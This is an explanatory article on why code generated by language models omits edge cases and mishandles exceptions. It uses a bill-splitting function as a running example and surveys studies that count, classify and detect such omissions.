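# Missing edge cases and runtime exceptions in LLM-generated functions: why they are left out and how to bring them to a reviewer

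## What an edge case is, and what it means to leave one out

An edge case is an input or condition at the limit of what code should accept: an empty list, the number zero, the last valid position in a sequence. Programmers often overlook such cases, and so do large language models. Given a short request for a small function, a model will usually return code that runs and gives right answers on ordinary inputs but goes wrong on inputs not mentioned in the request. Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, found such omissions in every model they tried, including the strongest. One of their test tasks, a function that divides a sum of money between several people, is small enough to follow line by line and goes wrong in more than one way.

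### Functions, contracts and exceptions

A function is a named piece of code that takes inputs and returns a result. For example, Python's `len("abc")` takes a string and returns 3. A function's specification is any statement of what it must do, from a one-line request ("split this bill between n people") to a long list of rules. MIT's *Reading 6* (2020), a text for its software construction course, treats a specification as a contract between the caller, which is the code that uses the function, and the implementer, who writes the function. The caller must meet the precondition, which has to be true when the function is called. The implementer must then ensure the postcondition, which has to be true when the function finishes. For a function `find` that looks up a value in a list, the precondition might be that the value occurs exactly once, and the postcondition that the function returns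 the value's position. If the caller breaks the precondition, the function is "free to do anything", including stopping with an error, returning an arbitrary number or never returning.

The precondition also separates edge cases from invalid inputs. With `find`, a value in the last position is an edge case because the call is legal and the function must return a correct answer. A list that lacks the value is an invalid input because it violates the precondition, so the function may reject it, correct it or leave the result undefined.

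Whether an empty string or list is an edge case or an invalid input depends on the function's specification. Under the convention that MIT teaches, an empty value is legal unless the specification forbids it, whereas a null value (`None` in Python) is illegal unless the specification allows it. Python's `len` function fits this convention, since `len("")` returns 0 and `len(None)` raises an error. Among Haeri and Ghelichi's tasks, a function that merges overlapping intervals must return an empty list when it receives one, so the empty list is an edge case. A function that takes a median must raise an error for an empty list, which makes the list an invalid input.

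To raise an error is to signal an exception, which the Python documentation's *Errors and Exceptions* chapter describes as an error detected while a program runs. For example, `1/0` raises a `ZeroDivisionError`, and `'2' + 2` raises a `TypeError`. A programmer can also raise an exception on purpose, for instance with `raise ValueError("n must be at least 1")`. Either way, the exception passes from the function to the code that called it, then to that code's caller, and so on until it reaches a handler, a block of code that names the type of exception it handles. One handler in the documentation catches the `ValueError` that occurs when a user types something other than a number, and asks the user again. If no handler matches, the program stops with an error message. For many invalid inputs, an exception is the correct result, because it signals the problem to the caller immediately.

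An oracle is any means of deciding whether an output is right. It can be a person, a trusted reference implementation, or a test that checks for `[4, 3, 3]` when three people share ten cents. For their oracle, Haeri and Ghelichi wrote a set of tests for each task and kept them hidden from the models.

### A function that loses ten cents

The task is to split a total, in cents, into n near-equal parts. Here is one model's attempt from the paper's appendix, where the function has the shorter name `split`. The comments are not in the original.

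```python
def split_money(total_cents, n):
    if n <= 0:                      # nobody to pay
        return []                   # give back an empty list
    base = total_cents // n         # whole cents for each person
    remainder = total_cents % n     # cents left over
    # the first few people get one extra cent each
    return [base + (1 if i < remainder else 0) for i in range(n)]
```

Haeri and Ghelichi require the function to follow five rules. The parts must add up to exactly the total. No two parts may differ by more than a cent. Any extra cents go to the first recipients. The last two rules require the function to raise an error if n is below 1 and if the total is negative. The model that wrote the code received only a plain-language request, which included none of these rules.

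| Call | Result | Under the five rules |
|---|---|---|
| `split_money(10, 3)` | `[4, 3, 3]` | right |
| `split_money(2, 3)` | `[1, 1, 0]` | right |
| `split_money(0, 3)` | `[0, 0, 0]` | right |
| `split_money(10, 0)` | `[]` | wrong, should raise an error |
| `split_money(-10, 3)` | `[-3, -3, -4]` | wrong, should raise an error |
| `split_money(10, 2.5)` | `TypeError` | no rule covers it |

The arithmetic is correct on ordinary inputs. The `//` operator divides and rounds down, so ten cents split among three people gives each person 3 cents. The `%` operator gives the remaining cent, which goes to the first person. The code also handles two edge cases, a total of zero and fewer cents than people.

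With zero recipients the first two lines take over and return an empty list. Its parts add up to nothing, so ten cents have vanished, and no signal tells the caller. A program that goes on to record each payment will walk through an empty list, record nothing and finish normally. Oddly, the function would have done better here without those two lines. Python would have tried to divide 10 by 0 and raised a `ZeroDivisionError`, which is at least an error. (Deleting the lines would not be a full repair. With n at -2 the division succeeds, `range(-2)` is empty, and the function returns an empty list again.)

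The negative total is harder to judge by eye. Dividing -10 by 3 and rounding down gives -4 with a remainder of 2, so the first two people each get one cent added back, and the result is `[-3, -3, -4]`. The parts add up to -10 and differ by no more than a cent, so they would pass a quick check. But suppose three people share a ten-cent purchase as `[4, 3, 3]` and the shop then refunds it by calling the same function with -10. The refund totals ten cents, but the first person, who paid 4 cents, gets 3 back, and the third, who paid 3, gets 4 back.

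The call with 2.5 recipients fails by accident. Both `//` and `%` accept fractions, so the function runs until its last line, where `range` requires an integer. The resulting error message is about a "float" not being an integer and mentions neither money nor people. This is arguably tolerable, since the function returns nothing false. But `split_money(10, 2.0)` fails the same way, and a caller could easily make that call after reading the number 2 from a spreadsheet.

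In the main experiment, two Claude models wrote six drafts of the function between them, and all six failed the hidden tests.

### Four faults that look alike

Each of these failures needs a different repair, so it helps to distinguish them, even though people tend to describe them all as code that "misses edge cases".

Sometimes the code mishandles a legal value at the boundary. The `split_money` draft avoids this mistake, but changing one character could introduce it. The rule rejects only totals below zero, so a check that rejects totals of zero or less would raise an error for a legal total of zero. Another of Haeri and Ghelichi's tasks, `format_duration`, turns seconds into text such as "1h" and must leave out any unit that is zero. Code that follows this rule for a duration of zero leaves out every unit and returns an empty string, but the rules require "0s". The fix is to compute the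 right answer for that value, and adding a check that rejects it would make the problem worse.

A different fault is to let an invalid input through. Under the five rules, zero recipients and a negative total are both invalid, but the output shows little sign of the problem in either case. Another example is the `truncate` task, which shortens a text to a maximum length and ends it with an ellipsis. One model's draft kept the first `max_len - 1` characters and added the ellipsis. When the maximum length is 0, this cuts the text at position -1, which in Python keeps all but the last character, so a caller who asks for no characters gets a text as long as the original. The code needs a check at the top that raises an error.

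A missing edge case can also be a supported variant, an ordinary, valid form of input that the function should accept but has no branch for. Haeri and Ghelichi had models rewrite version-number functions from `packaging`, a widely used Python library, and the drafts treated a version as integers separated by dots. Real version strings may also have a leading "v" or a pre-release tag. A related weakness is *CWE-478* in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software weaknesses maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. It describes a chain of conditions that lacks a default case for whatever the listed conditions do not match. A default case that raises an error would at least expose the gap, but handling the variant requires a new branch.

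The remaining fault is to catch an error and hide it. MITRE's *Detection of Error Condition Without Action* covers code that detects a specific error but does nothing to handle it. Suppose `split_money` had no check on n, but caught the `ZeroDivisionError` from the division and returned an empty list. The caller would get exactly what the present draft returns, an ordinary-looking list, so the handler would be a silent fallback. Fixing this fault often means removing code. The Python documentation advises programmers to catch exceptions as specifically as possible and let unexpected ones pass on to the caller.

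The printed draft falls somewhere between the last of these and a plain failure to reject bad input. It detects that n is zero before any exception arises, but then returns a value that hides this. The presence of a check proves little, and this matters more than how the draft is classified, because a reviewer who skims the code and sees `if n <= 0` may well conclude that the case has been handled.

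### What is at stake

A crash is the most visible consequence and often the mildest. MITRE's *CWE-754*, on failing to check for unusual conditions, describes how a function can return data in a bad state that later operations use without checking. In one example, a program reads each user's private file into the same block of memory, assuming every file is exactly one kilobyte long. If an attacker supplies a shorter file, it overwrites only part of the block, and the program treats the previous user's remaining data as the attacker's own. The programmer may have been right that short files never occur in normal use, but MITRE points out that attackers can create unusual conditions on purpose.

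OWASP, a foundation that works on web application security, included this problem in its 2025 list of the ten main risks, under the heading "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions". MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025* lists 24 catalogue entries under that heading, including division by zero, missing parameters, uncaught exceptions and "failing open", where a system that hits an error grants access it should have refused. eSecurity Planet's *OWASP Top 10 2025 Released* gives the possible results as data exposure, denial of service (making a system unavailable to its users) and attackers gaining privileges they should not have. Most of these risks have little to do with a function that splits a bill, but it can still corrupt a ledger and, as in the empty list example, could do so without stopping the program.

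### Missing from the code, or missing from the specification

Whether `split_money(10, 0)` is a bug depends on which text we judge the code against. It is a bug under the five rules, the standard used so far, but the model that wrote the function never saw those rules. The paper's own summary of the task is to "split a money total into n near-equal parts", which doesn't specify what should happen when n is zero.

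An omission in the code is a case that the specification settles and the code does not deal with. One can find it, at least in principle, by comparing the two. An omission in the specification is a case that the specification itself leaves open, and there comparison is no help, because there is nothing to compare the code with. In a lecture on specifications at the University of Washington (2023), the point was that without a precondition and a postcondition "we can't say whether the code is correct". That applies to a single case as much as to a whole function. Consider three specifications that a sensible person might write for zero recipients:

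- n must be at least 1, and the function promises nothing otherwise;
- if n is below 1, the function raises an error;
- if n is below 1, the function returns an empty list.

The same seven lines of code are acceptable under the first, broken under the second and correct under the third. Until somebody picks one, the code's handling of an empty list is neither right nor wrong. A tester who writes a test for that case has picked one, perhaps without noticing.

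Letting the model choose often does no harm. The five rules also omit a fractional number of recipients, and few people would mind a `TypeError` there. Other gaps have two defensible answers with different consequences. Haeri and Ghelichi's `excel_column` task converts a column number into spreadsheet letters, and its specification refers to positive integers. In three separate attempts at writing tests for it, a model included a test requiring an error for 0, but the reference implementation returns an empty string. Haeri and Ghelichi conclude that deciding between the two takes domain knowledge.

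With money, that knowledge is about the business. Whether refunds pass through `split_money`, and who should bear the odd cent if they do, depends on how the shop keeps its accounts, which you can't learn from reading the function. So someone who knows the purpose of the function, and will answer for its results, has to make the choice or approve one that a model proposes. That person may reasonably leave the case undefined. As MIT notes, a precondition can spare the implementer a slow check. But callers need a written precondition to know that they must not pass zero, and a request that never mentions zero doesn't give them one.

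## How often generated functions miss cases, and which ones

Researchers count missing cases by running tests and sorting the failures by cause, comparing the code with a version that a person wrote, feeding it inputs until it crashes, or scanning it for suspicious patterns without running it. These methods catch different omissions, and the percentages they produce often have different denominators. A figure of 20% may mean that a fifth of all functions miss a case, or that a fifth of the faulty functions do. To work out the overall rate from the second kind of figure, the reader also needs to know what share of the functions were faulty.

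### Sorting failed code by cause

The early counts started from code that had failed its tests. *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (Tambon, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2024) used CoderEval, a benchmark of functions from open-source projects. Three models, CodeGen, PanGu-Coder and Codex (which powered GitHub Copilot), had written ten versions of each Python function from its docstring, the short description at the top of a function. CoderEval ran unit tests on each version in place of the original. The researchers sorted a sample of 333 failures by hand into ten patterns. "Misinterpretation", where the code does something other than what the docstring describes, was the most common at 20.77%. "Missing Corner Case", where the code works except on some overlooked inputs, was second at 15.27%.

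The 15.27% is a share of labels rather than samples, since the ten percentages add up to 100 even though more than a third of the samples carry several labels. Counted by sample, missing cases appear in about 75 of the 333, or a little over a fifth. The share of labels also varies by model, from 5.58% for CodeGen to 19.86% for PanGu-Coder and 23.53% for Codex, the strongest of the three, where missing cases were the most common pattern. CodeGen's failures were more often syntax errors, unfinished functions or blunders such as an `if` and an `else` with identical contents, and a missing edge case rarely shows up in a function that never runs. As models make fewer crude mistakes, missing cases can make up more of the remaining bugs even while they become rarer.

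Tambon and colleagues also surveyed 34 people who use or study such models. Missing corner cases was the only pattern they rated as rather hard to diagnose. One respondent, looking at an example about network addresses, said "I would very much forget about IPv6", the newer form of internet address.

Dou, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?*, classified 5,072 bugs in code from seven models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3. Two of their three task sets, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, consist of short Python exercises from older benchmarks with extra tests added. Errors of understanding and logic were the largest class of bugs. Missing checks for corner cases made up 54.4% of that class on HumanEval+ and 30.1% on MBPP+.

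We can estimate a rate per function from these figures. Averaged over the seven models, about 25% of the HumanEval+ answers had an error of understanding or logic, so roughly one answer in seven missed a corner case. On MBPP+, the same calculation gives about one in twenty. All seven models are now old, but these rates at least measure missed cases as a share of all answers, including the correct ones.

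### Counting the checks that people write

A failed test reveals only the omissions that somebody thought to test for. Li, He and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-Generated Code*, compared generated code directly with the human original instead. Four small open models, two sizes each of Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeekCoder, wrote 230 Java functions from CoderEval. The researchers discarded whatever did not compile and counted the conditions in the rest, a condition being a single true-or-false test such as `x > 5` in an `if`, `for` or `while` statement. They then gave each generated function a score:

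score = (conditions it shares with the human version + conditions only it has) / (conditions in the human version) − 1

A score below zero counts as "less robust". On average, 43.1% of the functions scored below zero, ranging from 33.9% for the larger Qwen model to 52.3% for the smaller DeepSeek model. Another 42.9% scored exactly zero, and 14.1% scored above zero.

The formula allows a lower weight for the second term in the first bracket, but the researchers set it to 1, so the two terms add up to the number of conditions in the generated code, whatever those conditions check. "Less robust" here therefore means "has fewer conditions than the human version", and a pointless condition offsets a missing one.

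A reference version of `split_money` that follows the five rules needs two checks, one for n below 1 and one for a negative total. The draft in the previous section has only the check on n. Counting only `if` checks, it scores 1/2 − 1 = −0.5, which correctly places it among the less robust functions. But its check on n counts in full despite being faulty, and adding any other `if` would raise the score to zero, equal to the reference. The 43.1% is therefore a rough indicator, and it could be too high or too low, since human authors also write checks that a function doesn't need.

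Li and colleagues learned more by reading 400 of the low-scoring functions. They found seven kinds of omission, and the first four in this table accounted for about 90% of all the problems:

| Missing check | What it would catch | Example in `split_money` |
|---|---|---|
| Null | an input that is absent altogether | the total is `None` |
| Specific value | one special value, such as a length of zero | n is 0 |
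| Range | a value or position beyond a limit | the total is below zero |
| Boolean value | a flag showing that the program is in a different state | none |
| Type | an input of the wrong kind | n is 2.5 |
| Assertion | a condition that the programmer takes for granted | the parts do not add up to the total |
| Error handling | an operation that can fail, such as opening a file | none |

Null checks were the most common omission. In a small share of cases, the model wrote a check but got it wrong, for instance by using `<` where the human version had `<=`. About 70% of the problems were in the first line of the function, where programmers usually validate inputs. Generated and human code differed mostly in the checks that stop a bad value before it causes a failure. They used exception handlers about equally often, in roughly 3% of functions.

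A missing null check is not always a fault, though. Under MIT's convention, a function doesn't have to check for null unless its specification allows null. Li and colleagues used the human version as their standard, and some of the programmers who wrote it will have been more cautious than their specifications required.

### Running the code until it breaks

Fuzzing runs a program on many randomly altered inputs and records which ones make it crash or hang, so it needs no reference version. In *Artificial-Intelligence Generated Code Considered Harmful*, Chong, Yao and Neamtiu (2024) fuzzed 15 common data structures and algorithms that GPT-4o had written in C, along with human versions from popular GitHub projects. They report 451 distinct crashes and 12 hangs for the generated code, compared with 364 crashes and 6 hangs for the human code.

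The generated programs had more crashes in total only because three of the human programs had bugs that made fuzzing impossible. The generated versions of those three crashed 117 times. On the other 12, the generated code crashed less often than the human code (334 times to 364) but hung more often (11 times to 6). All 15 generated programs passed the researchers' unit tests, which included edge cases such as removing an item from an empty queue, while three of the human programs failed them.

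The paper's close reading of the code gives better evidence of missing checks. In one task, a function creates a graph with V points. The human version stops if V is negative or if the computer cannot supply the memory. GPT-4o reproduced the human code for this task but left out both checks. An automatic scan of 220 programs found 81 places in the generated code where an unchecked number could determine how much memory the program requests, compared with 61 in the human code.

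*Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, August 2026) is the largest and most recent count of this kind. It covers 86,726 generated programs that failed to compile or stopped with an error while running. Seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and gpt-oss:120b, wrote the programs in four languages for 1,651 programming-contest problems. None of the seven was among the strongest models available by that date. Of the errors, 34,057 occurred at run time. GPT-4.1-mini sorted these into classes, and it agreed with human labels on 81% to 91% of a sample, depending on the language. The table shows the shares of each language's runtime errors that fell into the four classes relevant to missing cases when the models received a plain prompt.

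| Class of runtime error | C++ | Java | C | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-bounds access | 60.0% | 45.5% | 51.1% | 28.1% |
| Numeric overflow | 3.8% | 5.4% | 4.9% | 44.0% |
| Wrong assumption about input format | 4.3% | 25.8% | 1.2% | 22.2% |
| Division by zero | 4.6% | 2.3% | 3.1% | 0.7% |

Out-of-bounds access, which means using a position that a list does not have, accounts for about 41% of the runtime errors across the four languages. In one Java program, a loop reads the entry two places before the current one, so at position 1 it tries to read position −1. The model didn't write the separate rule that the loop needed for its first steps.

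Numeric overflow occurs when a result is too large for the space that the program has set aside for it. A common size of integer, 32 bits, cannot hold anything above 2,147,483,647. Suppose a Java program stores money in such integers, as cents, and adds two bills of $15 million each. The sum, 3,000,000,000 cents, does not fit, and Java carries on with −1,294,967,296. If the program then hands this number to a Java version of the `split_money` draft, the function will divide a negative total among the recipients and raise no error. Rust, in its debug mode, would have stopped the program at the addition. (Python avoids the problem because its integers grow as needed.)

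Nogueira and colleagues counted only programs that stopped with an error. In C, C++ and Java, an overflow produces a wrong number and the program may finish normally, so the number of overflows in those languages is unknown. The 44% for Rust therefore doesn't mean that models are ten times worse at arithmetic in Rust. The figures for input format differ for a similar reason. The usual input functions in C and C++ skip blank space and can pass on wrong values, whereas those in Java and Rust tend to raise an error.

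A count of crashes can even make worse code look better. It would miss both wrong results from `split_money`, the empty list and the badly divided refund, because the function returns normally in both cases. Without its check on n, the draft would stop with an error at zero recipients and be counted as a failure.

The percentages also don't show how much the number of errors varied between models. On the same Java problems and with the same prompt, qwen2.5:14b produced 924 runtime errors and gpt-oss:120b produced 132, about a seventh as many. The proportions were similar, with out-of-bounds access making up 50% of the errors for qwen2.5:14b and 42% for gpt-oss:120b. Asking the models to reason step by step before writing code changed little. They produced 4,090 Java runtime errors with this instruction and 4,051 without it.

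Showing a model its own error rarely led to correct code. After a failure, each model received feedback and had up to two more attempts. Depending on the class of error, the new code passed all the tests in 3.6% to 9.9% of cases. The figures for out-of-bounds access and overflow appear to be 4.5% and 7.3%. In 62% to 75% of cases, the program still stopped with an error or no longer compiled. In the rest, it ran to the end but gave a wrong answer, and this happened more often than a correct answer in every class. These figures probably understate how often the models repaired the original error, because a program can get past its crash and then fail for an unrelated reason.

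Chong and colleagues had similar trouble with GPT-4o. When they asked it to rewrite programs to avoid a particular kind of flaw, the number of unchecked memory requests fell from 40 to 24, but the number of out-of-bounds flaws rose by three.

### A study that favours the models

*Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* (Santa Molison, Moraes and colleagues, August 2025) reports what looks like the opposite result. The study compared GPT-4o's solutions to Python problems from APPS, a collection of 10,000 questions from contest and practice websites, with the human solutions in the collection. It used SonarQube to find bugs, a program that checks code against a list of rules without running it. Human code accounted for the great majority of the reported bugs at every level of difficulty.

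The paper gives a "bug rate" of 87.5% for the most severe bugs in human solutions to introductory problems. The percentages for each level of difficulty add up to 100 across the human solutions and three sets of generated ones, so 87.5% is a share of all the bugs found at that level. The proportion of human solutions with a bug could be quite small.

The researchers also ran 15 solutions from each set. All 15 human solutions passed their tests. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o passed 8, and a version with extra training on 240 of the questions passed 7, although SonarQube had found the fewest problems in that version's code. GPT-4o did best, with 13, when the prompt included human solutions to the same question. One generated solution failed with a `ValueError` because it tried to convert unsuitable input to an integer. The sample is small, but these results are evidence against the idea that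 the generated code was more reliable.

Much of the disagreement comes from what SonarQube can detect. It looks for patterns that would be suspicious in any program, such as importing a whole library that the solution never uses, an issue it rated "critical". No general rule could cover the requirement that a bill have at least one payer, so the short, tidy `split_money` draft would probably pass. The results also depend on the scanner. Chong and colleagues also scanned code from GPT-4o, using a tool that looks for memory errors in C, and found slightly more problems in the generated code than in the human code (128 against 116).

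The human code also differs. A contest problem normally states the format and limits of its input, so a contestant told that n is at least 1 has no reason to check it. The human functions in CoderEval come from working projects, where other code may well pass in a null. Leaving out such checks therefore makes a model's code worse than the human version in a project, but not in a contest. Tambon and colleagues' figures fit this explanation. Missing corner cases made up 10% of the labels for self-contained functions and 22% for functions that depend on public libraries, perhaps because the docstrings didn't explain how to use the library.

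Still, contest problems alone cannot explain the result, because Nogueira and colleagues also used them and collected thousands of errors by running the code, which SonarQube does not do. The SonarQube counts are therefore weak evidence about missing cases.

Records from real projects don't always list missing cases separately, which makes it hard to tell how often these omissions get past a benchmark and into use. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) sorts 562 rejected pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from AI coding agents by reason for rejection, but has no category for missing cases. The closest category, "incomplete implementation", covers 15 of the requests and could include any kind of unfinished work.

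### Whose rules, and did the request state them?

The number of missing cases counted can depend on the reference solution, as one CoderEval task shows. The docstring describes a function, `is_local`, that checks whether a given name or address is "the localhost", meaning the computer on which the program is running. Codex wrote a function that accepts `localhost`, `127.0.0.1` and `::1`. The human-written reference solution accepts the first two and the computer's own network name, which it looks up in three ways. Tambon and colleagues labelled Codex's version "Missing Corner Case" because it lacks the network name. But the reference solution leaves out `::1`, the address by which a computer refers to itself under IPv6, so it would also be missing a case if it were judged against Codex's version.

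Readers should find out who wrote the hidden rules before trusting a rate of missing cases. A reference solution from a working project reflects what that project needed. Rules written for a study, like Haeri and Ghelichi's, can be more systematic, but researchers studying missing cases tend to choose tasks and rules that expose them.

It is just as important to check whether the request given to the model stated those rules. The request for `split_money` did not. In another CoderEval task, `force_string`, a stray line break made the docstring ambiguous, and up to 72% of the bugs in that task were classified as "Missing Corner Case". Some researchers try to keep such tasks out of their counts. Tambon and colleagues excluded functions that rely on other parts of their project, because they judged that even a human programmer would struggle to write them from the docstring. Dou and colleagues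 put unclear problems in a separate category, which held about 5 of their 600 contest problems and none of the short exercises.

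## Why people and models leave the cases out

A generated function can lack a check because the request did not mention the case, because the model did not add the check unprompted, or because the tests that developers use to train and rank the model do not cover it. Researchers have measured parts of each explanation, but no experiment seems to have compared them, and some of the causal links are still guesses. The causes can also combine. For example, a request may leave out the case of zero recipients, the model may not add a check for it, and the code may still pass every test.

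### People think of the normal path

Someone who asks for a function to split a bill pictures a bill and some people, so they don't think of the case with zero people, which doesn't arise when splitting a real bill. In an experiment described in the next section, programmers handled more exceptional conditions when they had a structured aid for recalling them. This suggests that people often know about such conditions but don't think of them at the right moment.

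There is little direct data on what people leave out of their requests, but their tests show which cases they thought worth checking. Marcilio and Furia's *How Java Programmers Test Exceptional Behavior* analysed more than 1.1 million tests from 1,157 popular open-source projects. Only 13.2% of the tests dealt with exceptions, and a third of the projects had no such tests. These were fairly careful projects, since the study excluded those with no tests or only automatically generated ones.

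The right percentage of exception tests is hard to determine, because a function with one error condition may need one test for it and several for ordinary results. The count also excludes tests of errors that a function reports in other ways, such as by returning a special value. Projects with more tests also tended to have more exception tests, so exceptions may go untested partly because projects have too few tests overall.

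Lima, Rocha and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Exception Handling Testing Practices in Open-Source Libraries*, measured how much of the error-handling code the tests run in 27 Java libraries, most of them more than a decade old. In the median library, the tests ran over 80% of all instructions, but only 43% of the `throw` instructions, which raise exceptions, and 45% of the instructions in `catch` blocks, which handle them.

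The researchers also tested whether the test suites could detect faults in exception handling. They made 12,331 copies of the libraries, each with one change to the exception handling, and the tests detected 68% of the changes. About half of the changes deleted a `throw` statement, so that the function no longer rejected something it used to reject. The per-library figures add up to 1,908 undetected deletions out of 6,627, or 29%.

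Greg Wilson (2022), who reviewed the study, called it "welcome news" and had expected a much lower detection rate. But the coverage and detection results are hard to reconcile. In one library, BCEL, the tests ran 1% of the `throw` instructions yet supposedly detected 73% of the deletions, even though a test cannot detect the deletion of a line it never runs. Perhaps some of the altered programs no longer compiled and the tool counted them as detected, in which case the 68% is too high and the tests are weaker than they appear.

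Wilson attributes part of the neglect to the difficulty of simulating timeouts, dropped connections and permission errors. That is a good explanation for an untested handler around a network call, but not for the lack of a one-line test of `split_money(10, 0)`.

### Do models learn the habit from human code?

Models learn to program largely from published code. If that code neglects errors, models might learn to neglect them too. No study appears to have tested this directly. Researchers could do so by training two models on code that differs only in how thoroughly it handles errors, then comparing the code the models write.

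*Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 114 papers on flaws in training data and flaws in generated code. It reports that few studies isolate one property of the data while keeping the model the same, and that outputs can't be traced reliably to their sources when the training data is undisclosed. It also cites experiments in which filtering or rewriting the data changed the quality of the code, so a link between the two kinds of flaws is possible. One example is an obsolete Python library that appears both in a training example and in code generated for a different task. Missing checks could spread differently, though, because a model that repeats an outdated library name is copying something present in the data.

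The Java studies are also weaker support than they seem, because they measure tests, and a project can check its inputs thoroughly without ever testing those checks. The 27 libraries contain thousands of `throw` statements for models to learn from. Li and colleagues' comparison in the previous section is even harder to reconcile with simple imitation, because the human functions contained checks that the generated versions lacked. A model that reproduced human habits exactly would have written about as many. Thin training material may contribute to the problem, but it can't fully explain it.

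### The request leaves a gap, and the model fills it

Every function does something when n is zero, even if its author never considered the case. A model told only to "split a money total into n near-equal parts" therefore has to pick a behavior for that case, deliberately or not. The draft in the first section returned an empty list, which is a plausible guess, since no people means no parts. A careful programmer might have asked what the function should do, but models seldom ask, as a later section shows.

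*An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) tested this kind of guessing in a small experiment. A Claude Sonnet model had to write a program that predicts the behaviour of a simulated environment, using a description and 40 examples. A special rule applied inside two circular zones. In the control run, the description stated the rule, and the model wrote both zones correctly at the first attempt. In the other three runs, the description omitted the rule. The model had up to five rounds of revision in each and never found the right form, even in the run whose examples covered both zones. It wrote substitutes, such as a threshold along a line or a circle measured from the wrong position. Four runs are very few, but GPT-5 models had made the same kinds of error in larger trials.

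So the model could write the rule and did so as soon as it was told. *Beyond Postconditions* (2025) reports similar evidence for preconditions. Researchers asked models to turn plain-language descriptions of HumanEval+ tasks into formal contracts. When the request covered both the precondition and the postcondition, 66.7% to 81.1% of the contracts were sound, depending on the model. The share was much lower when the request covered only the postcondition. This gap is partly built into the comparison, because a postcondition without a precondition must hold for every input, including invalid ones, and it often doesn't. Still, the models could usually state which inputs were valid when the request asked for a precondition.

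If gaps in the request are the problem, it should help to make the task's requirements explicit in a contract before writing any code. *Better Specifications, Better Code* (2026) describes a system that does this. A specially trained model reads the task and writes the contract. The system then checks the contract for omissions and mistakes, tries up to five times to repair it, and passes it, along with the task, to an ordinary model, which writes the code.

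Such a contract can add only so much, because it comes from the same request as the code. A model can spell out what the request implies, such as that a number of people should be a whole number, but it can't find out whether the shop sends refunds through `split_money`. The incomplete request almost fully explains why a model leaves out cases like refunds, since the model had no other source for the answer. It explains the omission of zero recipients less well. Many programmers would reject zero without being told to, so we still need to explain why a model that knows about division by zero doesn't mention this case.

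### A missing case gives the model nothing to look at

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can notice missing content. It gave each model original poems, number sequences and GitHub pull requests, along with copies from which about a tenth of the lines or numbers had been removed. The model had to list exactly what was missing, which a few lines of ordinary code could do perfectly.

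The score, called F1, combines the share of missing lines that the model found with the share of its listed lines that were actually missing. A perfect score is 100. The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 69.6. Pull requests, the only task involving code, were the hardest, and no model scored above 40.0 on them. In a reverse test, three models had to find lines from *Harry Potter* that had been inserted into the poems and pull requests. They scored about 99.5 on the poems and at least 86.2 on the pull requests, so they found additions far more easily than omissions.

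Fu and colleagues' explanation concerns attention, the mechanism by which these models use earlier text. As a model produces each word, it assigns weights to the pieces of text it has already received, and the pieces with the largest weights have the most influence on what comes next. An added line is a piece of text that can receive a large weight. A deleted line leaves nothing behind to receive one. To test this, the researchers put the words "missing line" at each gap:

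| Model | Average score, gaps unmarked | Average score, gaps marked | Pull requests, unmarked | Pull requests, marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9 | 83.3 | 35.7 | 64.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 35.5 | 52.1 | 31.3 | 46.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2 | 62.1 | 29.0 | 46.8 |

The improvement fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. A marker gives the model text to attend to, but it also shows how many gaps there are and where, which would help almost any reader. Letting models reason at length before answering raised scores by only 7.9% on average and used about 8,000 extra tokens (word fragments) per task.

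These scores are from early 2025, and results for the newest models don't seem to be available. Two studies from August 2026 cover later models on related tasks.

When software drafts a doctor's notes from a recorded consultation, companies often use a second model as a judge to check the note against the transcript. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested such judges on 500 pairs of notes. Each pair had one sound note and one with a single planted fault, either a missing fact or something added or altered. The study measured how often each of eight versions of a judge gave the faulty note the lower score, counting ties as half, so that guessing would give 50%. The rate was 79% to 94% for additions and alterations, but only 50% to 63% for missing facts. Two of the versions showed the same pattern with a Gemini model.

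Changing the task helped the judge detect omissions. One model listed the facts in the transcript, and the judge then decided separately whether each fact was present in the note. On held-out pairs, a judge with a plain prompt got 57% of the omission pairs right. Adding a list of facts to its prompt raised this to 63%, and asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 79%. Giving the plain judge more time to reason, with no list, brought it to 67%. Rewording the instructions, taking several votes and using software to improve the prompt never produced a usable detector.

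The same change is easy to make with code. Asking "Does this function raise an error when n is 0?" instead of "Does this function miss any cases?" directs a model to a particular line. Even so, Fox and colleagues' two best methods flagged only 25% and 37% of the notes with omissions, at false-alarm rates of 2.7% and 6.2%.

People miss omissions too, though perhaps not for the same reason. Fox and colleagues cite a separate study in which doctors reviewed drafted messages to patients and caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors, with about equal success on omissions and false statements. The tasks were different, so this is only weak evidence that the particular difficulty with omissions is specific to models.

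Somebody also has to list the cases. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a perfect judge needs such a list. Suppose a reviewer, whether a person or a model, can always tell whether `split_money` should reject a given input, but can check only some of the possible inputs. The reviewer can expose any wrong rule in the specification by checking it. But if a rule for negative totals is missing and the reviewer never thinks of negative totals, every check will give the same result as if the specification were complete.

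In one test, GPT-5.1 reviewed lists of words that were supposed to satisfy a simple rule, such as containing a double letter, and was shown all 15 candidate words. It caught 94% of the wrong words that the researchers had planted and restored 64% of the right words that they had removed. But it also proposed removals from 64% of the lists that were already correct, and additions to 54% of them. Subtracting these false alarm rates leaves a clear advantage of 30 points for wrong words, but only 9 points for missing words, which could be chance.

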